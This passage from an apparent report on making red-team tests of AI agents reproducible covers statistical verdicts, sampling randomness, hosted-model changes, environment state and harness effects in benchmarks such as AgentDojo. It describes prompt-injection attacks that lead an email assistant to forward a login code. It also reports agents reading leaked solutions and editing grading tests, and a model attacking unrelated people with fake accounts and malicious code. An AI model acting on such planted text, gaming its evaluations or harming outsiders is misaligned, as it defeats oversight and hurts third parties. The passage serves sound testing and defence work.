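An attacker also decides when to try again. A scheduler starts a test at an unlucky moment by accident, but an attacker can look for the conditions that work best and return to them. An average over conditions is therefore a fair measure of risk only if the attacker can't choose among them. If the Java server test were an attack, its average success rate over the suite's orders would be 10.9%, and five independent attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. An attacker who had learned to attack from a cold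 start would succeed 39.1% of the time on each attempt, and at least once in five attempts 92% of the time.

Most of the remedies are still useful once a team changes what it does with the results.

| Remedy | Purpose in software testing | Use for attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Find a pass that excuses a failure | Choose the stopping rule in advance and count every result |
| Quarantine | Stop an unreliable test from blocking releases | Keep running the attack and leave the finding open |
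| Isolation | Stop tests from affecting one another | Start each run from the same clean state, then test in realistic surroundings too |
| Order randomisation | Reveal dependence on earlier tests | Vary the position of the planted text and the data around it |
| Flakiness score | Find the noisiest tests | Track how often the harmful action occurs in each version |
| Many seeds | Find limits that are too strict | Collect many samples under the settings that users have |

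Quarantine changes the most when applied to red-team findings. It was designed to let a team carry on as if a flaky test didn't exist. A team that did this with an attack would be ignoring a weakness just because it appears only some of the time.

### From pass or fail to a statistical verdict

If an agent's results vary from run to run, a test has to check how often something happens. Huo and colleagues call for such "distributional assertions" in agent testing, and for better ways to replay recorded runs. They say no comprehensive framework for managing the randomness exists yet. They also cite evidence that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, privacy and performance.

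*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) offers one way to build these tests. The framework treats an agent's pass rate as unknown and computes a confidence interval, the range of pass rates compatible with the results. The agent passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole range is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. With a required rate of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, while one that succeeds in 180 of 200 passes, although both succeeded 90% of the time. When AgentAssay is used to control whether a new version is released, a person decides if the verdict is inconclusive.

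Running every scenario 200 times is expensive, so AgentAssay can also use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. This test checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as there is enough to decide.

1. The tester chooses two rates to distinguish and two tolerable error rates. The first, α, is the chance of wrongly choosing the worse rate, and the second, β, is the chance of wrongly choosing the better one.
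2. After each run, the tester divides the probability of that result under the worse rate by its probability under the better rate, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total.
3. If the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α), the tester stops and accepts the worse rate. If it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the tester stops and accepts the better rate. Otherwise the tester runs the agent again.

The two teams from the email example could have used this to decide whether 5% or 30% better described the assistant. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25. Each successful attack adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, and each failed one adds ln(0.70/0.95), or −0.31. Two successes at the start would be enough to choose 30%, and eight failures at the start would be enough to choose 5%. Team B, which saw one success in 20 runs, could have stopped after 15 runs if the success had come among the first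 eight, or after eight runs if it had come later.

In exchange for these savings, the test only chooses between two rates and doesn't estimate the true one. If the true rate were about 15%, the test would tend to take longest and could end either way. The share of successes when the test stops is also misleading, since a team that stopped after two successes would have a record of 100%. A result in favour of 5% means only that the lower rate fits better than the higher one, not that the assistant is safe.

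Bhardwaj tested the framework with five models on three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code). The 7,605 runs cost $227 in total. In the main comparison, a fixed test used 100 runs and the sequential test used 22, which cut the average cost of a check by 78%, from about 29 cents to about 6 cents.

This figure comes from a comparison in which every agent passed every run. Each sequential test therefore stopped at the same point, and the paper reports exactly 22 runs with no variation. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more. Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 runs to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one at the same error rates, whichever rate is true, compared with roughly 100 for a fixed test. AgentAssay's worked example gives 52 and 34, but the 34 doesn't follow from the formula printed with it.

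The framework also compares "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise a run numerically by features such as the tools the agent called, the number of steps it took and the length of its answer. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while counting passes detected none, though the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 79% or 80%. The experiments hadn't yet introduced any known fault, so it is hard to tell successful detection from a false alarm. The claim of a 100% saving also needs care, because it comes from analysing runs that the system had already recorded. Old recordings can't show how a changed agent behaves, and Bhardwaj says that comparing two versions requires new runs of the new one.

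For security work, the number of runs is a bigger obstacle. AgentAssay recommends at most 30 runs per scenario in routine checks, to catch drops of 15 percentage points or more. An attack that failed in all 30 could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dutta and colleagues had already rejected Wald's test for their own tool, partly because rare failures require so many runs. They also objected that it uses only pass or fail results, so it misses values that come close to the limit. A red team might likewise want to know that an agent drafted the message to the stranger, even if it never sent it.

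Bhardwaj's calculations assume that the runs are independent and share one pass rate. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a provider might return stored responses or update the model partway through a test, and that using a language model as a judge adds errors. To avoid stored responses, Bhardwaj suggests varying the temperature and seed between runs, but changing the temperature can change the pass rate being measured. Bhardwaj also did not test agents under deliberate attack. An attacker who rewrites the planted text after each failure makes a different attempt each time, so Wald's error limits apply only when a team repeats the same attack under the same conditions.

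## Randomness in the model and the service that runs it

Statistical tests such as AgentAssay's treat an agent's runs as independent draws with one fixed success rate. The randomness comes mainly from how software picks each token of the language model's output, and partly from the computers that do the arithmetic. A team can control much of this randomness on its own machines but far less on a commercial service, where the success rate may also change from week to week.

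### From scores to a sampled token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which determines how strongly the highest scores dominate.

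Suppose the email assistant has just read the planted message and only three next tokens are plausible. One would begin the summary, one a call to open another message, and one a call to send mail.

| The next token begins | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| A call to open another message | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| A call to send mail | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

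Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes the dangerous call more than five times as likely. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The assistant would then never begin the call to send mail at this point, though it would do so every time if that call had the highest score.

Many services have a second setting, top-p. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the software selects tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches the chosen value, and ignores the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the first two tokens in the example already add up to 91%, so the software ignores the call to send mail. Two teams that both report a temperature of 1 could therefore get different results if their top-p settings differ, with one seeing the call in 9% of runs and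 the other in none.

Above temperature 0, the software uses a random number to choose each token. One simple method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.665 would start the summary, a draw between 0.665 and 0.910 would open another message, and anything higher would start the call to send mail. A seed fixes the sequence of draws but not the probabilities. If a tiny change in the arithmetic moves the second boundary from 0.9100 to 0.9102, a draw of 0.9101 picks a different token, and all later draws then apply to a different text.

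### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

Even with no random draws, the same prompt often gives different text from one run to the next, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

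A model's scores depend on very long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts and compute side by side. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a language model generates text, its output doesn't vary because these parts finish in an unpredictable order, contrary to a popular explanation. When the lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical.

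The order of addition depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, split their sums differently for small and large batches because that is faster. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a user's scores, even though no text passes between the requests.

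Those digits matter at temperature 0 only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

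In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied how such differences spread. They ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then repeated them with changing batches. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some 512-token answers matched completely. Once one token differed, most pairs of answers diverged almost immediately.

Batch size is only one of the conditions that can change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can too, especially in models that reason at length before answering. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixing the kernels won't make the output reproducible if the surrounding software feeds them different input, for instance because it split a long prompt differently or reused stored results from an earlier request.

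### What identical output costs

Making the output repeatable slows a server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built on this work.

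Gond and colleagues found that one request for deterministic output could slow every request in the same batch. SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a second.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes a block of them in a batch of fixed shape so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions disagree, it discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't ask for determinism skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the standard kernels and pads batches to a constant shape.

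### How one token changes a run

An agent's early wording becomes part of the prompt for everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, where the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites.

1. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens.
2. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check".
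3. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory.
4. The searches returned different results, and the second run went on to examine the code more carefully.
5. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file. The second put it in the right place and solved the task.

In the email example, a split like this could decide whether the assistant ever opens the planted message.

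Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on 500 real software issues, ten times for every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings per model, for a total of 60,000 runs. With DeepSWE-preview on the simpler harness, the median point at which two runs first differed was token 5 at the model's usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Runs averaged about 31 tool calls, so even when they first differed 51 tokens later, their paths had plenty of time to separate.

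The best and worst of the ten overall scores for each combination of model, harness and temperature differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Switching from the model's usual temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation of the ten scores, but it sometimes changed their average. On the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the issues at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about 64% at both settings. A red team that chooses temperature 0 to make its attack repeatable may therefore report a success rate that differs from the rate in the product people use.

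Runs that split early don't always end with different results. Devstral-2 had the same result in all five attempts on nearly three quarters of the issues, solving about 49% every time and failing about 24% every time. DeepSWE-preview, on the other harness, was less consistent, with mixed results over five attempts on about 37% of the issues.

Overall scores hide much of this randomness because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times for two models and found standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the models' ranking did not change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on its own servers, and the overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. But 16 of the 32 test cases behind that score passed in some runs and failed in others.

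An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. On one expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), improvements from routine engineering were similar across four runs, but an improvement that depended on an unusual idea appeared in only two.

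A stable benchmark average is weak evidence that a red-team finding will recur, because a finding usually concerns a single scenario. These studies also measured only ordinary work. Attacks that need an agent to do something unusual may be as erratic as the unusual idea, but this is a guess until someone repeats such attacks the way these studies repeated ordinary tasks.

### What outsiders can't fix on a hosted model

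A team that runs a model with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can keep the weights, software and chips unchanged. When a team sends requests to a provider instead, the provider controls all three, and in 2026 two large providers removed settings that testers had relied on.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and top-p as removed in the October 2026 version of its API, so a request that includes them returns an error. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't accept custom values for either. The model also doesn't return token probabilities, which could have shown a tester how close it came to a different action.

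Setting a seed never gave outsiders full control over a model's randomness. OpenAI used to offer "mostly deterministic" output for a fixed seed, and returned a code that identified the current configuration of its servers. Microsoft warned customers that responses could vary even when both the seed and the code matched. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer notes that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces. Google Cloud still documents temperature and seed settings, but promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response.

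The model's name doesn't fully identify the system a team tested either. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change. But the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples tokens can change, and Anthropic says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently.

OpenAI changes the model behind some of its names from time to time. It updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 7 October and again on 24 November. In September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An attack hidden in a screenshot might have worked before that fix and failed after it, or the reverse. OpenAI announced these changes, but to detect an unannounced one, an outsider would have to run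 the same tests regularly and watch for a shift in the results.

Routing and monitoring can also change what happens during a run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, safety classifiers can decline a request to Fable 5.2, and customers can choose to have another model, such as Claude Opus 5, answer it instead. A single trajectory may then contain output from two models. OpenAI checks for misalignment while GPT-6 Astra works and can stop a conversation for review. Because this check runs in parallel with the agent, a small timing difference might determine whether it stops a run before or after the harmful tool call.

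Even with a full copy of team A's conversation, team B may not be testing the model under the same conditions. If another account sends reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced for team A, Anthropic's system removes the reasoning and still processes the request. The response lists what was removed only if the sender used a special option, so team B could easily fail to notice that the model had lost its earlier reasoning. Default settings can also differ between models. If a request doesn't specify how much effort to spend, Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium effort and Fable 5.2 uses high effort.

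Finished products add a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, which outsiders often can't see. OpenAI's healthcare configurations also combine a model with a harness for clinical questions under one model name.

Eventually the provider withdraws the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing publicly released models and acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which CAISI used in its hijacking tests, left Anthropic's platforms in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, will follow on 22 January 2027. Anthropic is keeping the weights and hopes to make old models available again. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed* gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original version of GPT-5. OpenAI says some developers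 may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which could help a company with a contract but probably not an independent researcher.

### Would deterministic inference solve the problem?

Inference means running a trained model, and it is deterministic if the same request with the same settings and seed always returns the same output. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees that a little more randomness is harmless in systems that are already probabilistic. It has a strong argument for debugging, because a developer who can replay the exact run in which the assistant leaked a login code can inspect each step before the harmful call, provided the tools also return the same data. Gond and colleagues say that auditing and automated software checks also need repeatable output.

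A repeatable run is only one sample, however many times it is repeated. Suppose an attack works with 30% of seeds. If team A chooses one of those seeds and repeats the run 20 times, it gets 20 successes. With any other seed, it gets none. Team B can reproduce either result exactly, but neither 100% nor 0% is the success rate that users face.

If a team uses temperature 0 instead of a seed, small changes to the input can still change the result. Suppose 100 versions of the inbox differ only in a harmless detail, such as the date of a newsletter, and the attack always works on 30 of them and never on the other 70. Each result would be repeatable, but a team that tested only one version would not learn that the attack has a 30% success rate across all 100.

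The same limitation affects tests of a fix. If a developer adds a warning to the assistant's instructions and replays the harmful run with the old seed, the old draws apply to new probabilities because the prompt has changed. If the warning were useless and the new run amounted to a fresh draw, the attack would still fail 70% of the time, and the developer would then have a repeatable test that appeared to confirm the fix.

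A deterministic service can still produce varied output if the tester varies the seed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) treats variable output as essential to the model and opposes deterministic inference altogether, which goes too far. Team A could run 200 listed seeds and publish the list with its results, and team B could then check each run. To learn how often the attack works in practice, both teams would also have to vary the inbox and the wording of the user's request.

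However, such a service would have to accept a seed. If a hosted model always samples and customers cannot set the seed or temperature, batch-invariant kernels would remove the rounding differences, but the random draws would still change from run to run.

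## Environment state and the agent's harness

Even a deterministic model would act differently if its tools returned different data. Environment state is the data and conditions outside the model that an agent can read, change or be limited by at a given moment. In the email example, any of the following could determine whether the assistant forwards the login code.

| Part of the state | How it could change the outcome |
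|---|---|
| Mailbox | Newer mail may push the planted message off the first page of results, so the assistant never reads it |
| Files | The planted text may sit in an attachment that one team's copy of the inbox lacks |
| Databases | The mail tool may accept only recipients listed in a company address book |
| Accounts | The mail provider may have suspended the test account after an earlier batch of odd messages |
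| Clock | The planted message may be too old to count as "today's mail" |
| Network | The connection to the mail server may fail, and the assistant may give up or try again |
| Web pages | The planted message may rely on a linked page that has changed since the first test |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The harness may have saved a note that this user never shares codes |

The name on the test account can change an attack's success rate. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a GPT-4o agent with planted text. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of scenarios when the text addressed "the user" and in 23.2% when it used a wrong name. If team A's planted message greets the user by name and team B runs the same text on an account with a different name, team B could see about half the success rate.

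### Leftovers from earlier runs

During a run, the agent changes the environment's state, for instance by marking messages as read or sending mail, and outside events such as new mail can change it too. Any changes left in place become part of the next run's initial state. Software engineers know this problem from tests whose results depend on the order in which they run.

State left over from earlier runs can raise or lower the measured success rate, and adding more runs doesn't correct the error. Suppose the mail tool fetches only unread messages. Team A's first run marks the planted message as read, so the agent never sees the attack in the other 19. Or suppose a state check counts a success whenever the sent folder holds a message to the stranger. If the agent sends the code only in the fourth run and nobody empties the folder, the check reports a success in every run from the fourth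 to the twentieth. Team A would then publish 17 out of 20 instead of 1 out of 20.

### How AgentDojo sets up and checks a scenario

AgentDojo, the open-source framework that CAISI used for its hijacking tests, has four simulated environments. They are Workspace (email, a calendar and cloud storage), Slack (team messages and web pages), Travel and Banking. Each environment has user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so Workspace's 40 user tasks and six injection tasks made 240 scenarios. The four environments together had 629.

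A test goes through these steps:

1. The framework loads the starting state. In Workspace this is a set of program objects for the inbox, calendar and drive, filled with invented data. Some spots where a stranger's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, are placeholders.
2. An attack function turns the injection task into planted text and fills the placeholders. Every user task comes with a list of tool calls that would solve it, which helps testers put the text where an agent doing the task will read it.
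3. The agent receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Its tool calls run ordinary code that reads or changes the objects, so an email it sends becomes part of the simulated mailbox.
4. When the agent stops, one function decides whether it completed the user's task, using its answer and the state before and after the run. A second function checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

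A check that compares the environment state before and after a run can distinguish a message the agent sent from one that was already in the sent folder, so it doesn't mistake an old message for the agent's. AgentDojo's attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeds, normally with one attempt per scenario.

The contents of the starting state strongly affected the results. Attacks worked best when the text was planted near the end of a tool's response, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled a large part of what the tools returned.

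AgentDojo doesn't cover cases where a user gives the agent several tasks over time without clearing its context. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that in such cases, planted text could tell the agent to wait until a later task supplies the tools the attacker needs. A finding that depends on an earlier session therefore needs a different test.

### What CAISI changed in its port

CAISI ported AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models, and reports that its technical staff spent several days on improvements. They fixed bugs in the default scenarios, added asynchronous execution so that tests need not wait for one another, and gave the agent a command line on a Linux system that stood in for the user's computer. They also added injection tasks that involved running an untrusted program, stealing data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails.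 According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, published under CAISI's former name, the port also drops some low-quality tasks, and the original project has adopted most of the fixes.

As a result, two teams that both report an AgentDojo score may have run different tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 task combinations, up from 629. The *AgentDojo* version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect, lists 14 injection tasks for Workspace instead of six, and 20 user tasks for Slack instead of 21. It fixes all tasks at version 1.2.1, and Inspect runs the agent's loop of model outputs and tool calls.

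A port of a benchmark can evidently match the original on ordinary tasks and still produce a very different attack success rate. Inspect Evals compares results from its version of AgentDojo with AgentDojo's own leaderboard. With the same dated version of GPT-4o, the agent solved about 69% of the ordinary tasks in both, but the attack success rate was 47.7% on the leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two rates were close, at 7.3% and 8.5%. The GPT-4o results are a year apart, and the tasks and the software running the agent may also have differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the GPT-4o gap.

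### Ways to fix the state

Testers have several ways to start each run from the same state, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Container image, a packaged copy of files and software from which a fresh system starts | The files and installed programs | Hardware, memory limits and anything the agent downloads later |
| Snapshot, a saved copy of a whole machine or database | Everything stored there, including test data | Data on other companies' servers, and logins that expire after the save |
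| Reset between runs | Known leftovers, such as sent mail | Leftovers that the reset script doesn't cover, such as a tool's cache |
| Frozen clock | The date and time that local programs see | Clocks on outside servers, and how long each step really takes |
| Blocked network | Web pages and outside services | Answers already inside the environment, and the connection to a hosted model, which must stay open |
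| Pinned dependencies, a list of exact versions of the outside software a program needs | The versions of the listed packages | Packages missing from the list, and whether the old versions remain available |

Even with all of these in place, runs will differ because the model's output does, as Bjarnason and colleagues found at temperature 0.

It is also easy to leave part of an environment unpinned. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, pinned its container images. But the agents could still reach the internet, and for nine of the 89 tasks, an online dependency changed after the benchmark's release. Version 2.1 repaired 28 tasks, including those nine and others with unclear instructions or too little memory or time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across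 19 agents. A red team that reran an old scenario could see a shift of that size and wrongly attribute it to a new model.

### Memory limits and other infrastructure noise

Two teams can start from the same container image and still give the agent different amounts of memory and computing time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes.

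Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommended resources, the agent's score hardly changed, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. From the strictest setting to no limit, the score rose by six percentage points.

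On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues that need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this effect.

These experiments tested ordinary tasks, not attacks. Forwarding a login code takes almost no memory, so limits like these would probably matter little to the email attack. They could matter a lot to an attack that makes the agent download and run a program, because if the run fails during the download, the agent appears to have resisted the attack.

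Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to each task's container and the higher limit at which the system shuts it down. The gap between them should be wide enough to allow short peaks in use but not so wide that it changes the score. Terminal-Bench used the same approach for version 4.0, first running its tasks with far more resources than they needed and then choosing limits that didn't affect the results.

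### What open network access lets an agent find

An agent with internet access works in an environment that nobody can fully restore, and it may find the answer to its test online. CAISI used a language model to search its old evaluation records for such cases and had people check the successful ones.

Some came from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string. Many of the challenges come from past competitions, and participants have published their solutions. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of an online solution in three instances, and o3 did so in one. In one of the GPT-5 instances, the model downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the format of the secret string and submitted what it found. None of the other models, including several older ones, successfully used an online solution.

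Other cases came from SWE-bench Verified, whose issues developers have already fixed. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages. On two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to look at a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. Allowing only package downloads would not have prevented this, because o3 also installed the newest version of a library and read its source. Restricting agents to an archive of packages frozen at the date of the issue would work better.

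Successful cases were rare. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports them in at least 0.3% of Cybench records and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified records. But one published solution can reverse the result of a single scenario. An AI attacker that fails against a target in March may succeed in June because somebody has since posted instructions, even if the model and target haven't changed.

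Blocking the network doesn't remove answers that are already in the environment. CAISI discovered that agents had taken one Cybench secret from a configuration file included by accident. Resets can help. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests that would grade their work, but the edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original files before grading.

### Four hundred runs against one target

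Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, held the target constant and repeated the attack far more often than most studies do. Four models, acting as the attacking agents, each made 100 attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable server through three services. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got in through all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25.

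An early draft reported that Claude refused to continue in 42% of its runs. Erdem went through the full records and found that all 91 supposed refusals were the same error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The errors came back in about half a second, while real responses took at least two seconds on average. In one run, Claude had cooperated for four steps before the error appeared.

The harness retried requests that Anthropic rejected for exceeding the rate limit, but it recorded overload errors as refusals by the model. If this happened in the first two steps, the harness assured the model that the test was authorised. From the third step on, it stopped the run, which cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs.

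By Erdem's counts, all 58 runs without an overload error succeeded, compared with three of the 42 runs that had at least one. Claude's 61% success rate therefore mostly reflects how busy Anthropic's servers were that night, and a harness that waited and tried again might have recorded a rate near 100%. The errors also became more common as the night went on. Claude's success rate against one of the three services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50.

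The same mistake could lower the measured success rate of an attack on an agent. If eight of team B's 20 runs had ended in provider errors before the assistant read the planted message, its single success would be one in 12, not one in 20. Dropping every interrupted run can also mislead, because attacks that take more steps are more likely to be interrupted. It's safer to publish the number of interrupted runs alongside the successes and failures.

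The harness caused other differences between the models. Its code set the temperature to 0.3 for three models but left it out for Claude, which therefore ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. The harness also kept only about the last five exchanges for the three hosted models, while the local Qwen model saw its whole history. Qwen tried a password found on one service against another in 57% of runs, while Claude and Gemini never did. Longer memory may help explain Qwen's figure, but GPT-4o-mini, which had a shortened history, did the same in 49% of runs. Erdem concludes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of its memory.

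The target was also less constant than the title suggests. Erdem rebuilt the server for each batch, not each run, and used two machines with the same configuration. One of the attacker's tools kept results from earlier runs, so 398 of the 400 runs began with a cache that the first run on each machine had filled. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds in one step and didn't change the number of steps. The cache was harmless here, but confirming that required inspecting the tool's stored files.

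### The same model in two harnesses

To measure the effect of the harness directly, Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, varied the attacking agent's harness, not the target's. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes the experiment. Five models each ran in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each combination pursued 20 goals, such as extracting confidential data, against simulated applications, with five runs per goal and 1,000 runs in total. The models, instructions and targets were the same in both harnesses, and Lasso told the attackers to use only one tool, which sent messages to the target.

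Averaged over all models, the two harnesses had almost the same success rate, but Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK is built for Anthropic's models, so Lasso needed extra software to translate its requests for the others. With that translation, Kimi's attacks stopped after one turn on average, compared with 14.3 in deepagents. This is a compatibility fault and provides little evidence about Kimi's ability as an attacker, but a team that tested only the SDK could easily have mistaken it for a weakness of the model. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) gives slightly different figures for Kimi (about 24% and 1%) and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did almost equally well in both harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both harnesses but succeeded at different kinds of attack in each.

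TechTalks links such shifts to the way each harness assembles the prompt. Deepagents adds 7,041 characters after the tester's instructions, while the SDK puts most of its guidance in the tool descriptions. This explanation is plausible, but the harnesses differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't vary prompt order separately.

Lasso's result about content filters is more directly relevant to agents under attack. All requests passed through the same Microsoft safety filter. On four of the goals, it blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents and none from the SDK, apparently because the two harnesses format requests differently. A filter in front of the email assistant might likewise catch planted text in team A's harness but miss it in team B's.

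Lasso has a commercial interest in concluding that choosing a safe model isn't enough, but researchers without a product to sell also have reasons to separate the effects of the model and the harness. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) note in *Baselines Before Architecture* that recent papers on AI penetration testing often change both together, which hides where an improvement comes from. They ran three coding harnesses on 104 hacking tasks with the same GPT-5 model, budget and scoring rule. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists scores for combinations of model and agent software for the same reason.

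The harness's name does not identify its version. In autumn 2026 UK AISI fixed a fault in Inspect's approval step, where a person or program approves a tool call. Before the fix, the approver could receive inputs that Inspect had not validated or had converted differently. A scenario in which the assistant must ask before sending mail might therefore give different results before and after that update.

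Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show which old results users can keep. A change in the first number means that the tasks, tools or resources have changed, so users must rerun the agents. A change in the second means that only the scoring has changed, so they can regrade stored runs. A change in the third leaves existing results valid. A red team could number its scenarios the same way. Moving a planted message further down the inbox would require new runs. After correcting the check on the sent folder, the team could regrade the old runs, provided it had saved the final state of each.

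## Mocked, recorded and simulated tools

A red team can reset a mailbox between runs only if it controls the mailbox. Many agents use other companies' services, so testers often replace the real tools with mocks. This makes runs easier to repeat, but the results depend partly on how well the mocks imitate the real tools.

### Why red teams avoid real tools

An attack on a live system can do real harm. In July 2026, UK AISI gave models hacking challenges in a test environment from which they could reach the internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked people who had nothing to do with the challenge. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), it submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. *Predicting LLM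 Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that testing an unreleased model on live systems can cause the leaks and damage the test was supposed to predict.

Live services may also charge for every call or limit how many a customer can make. Personal applications need accounts full of private data, which testers can't share with another team.

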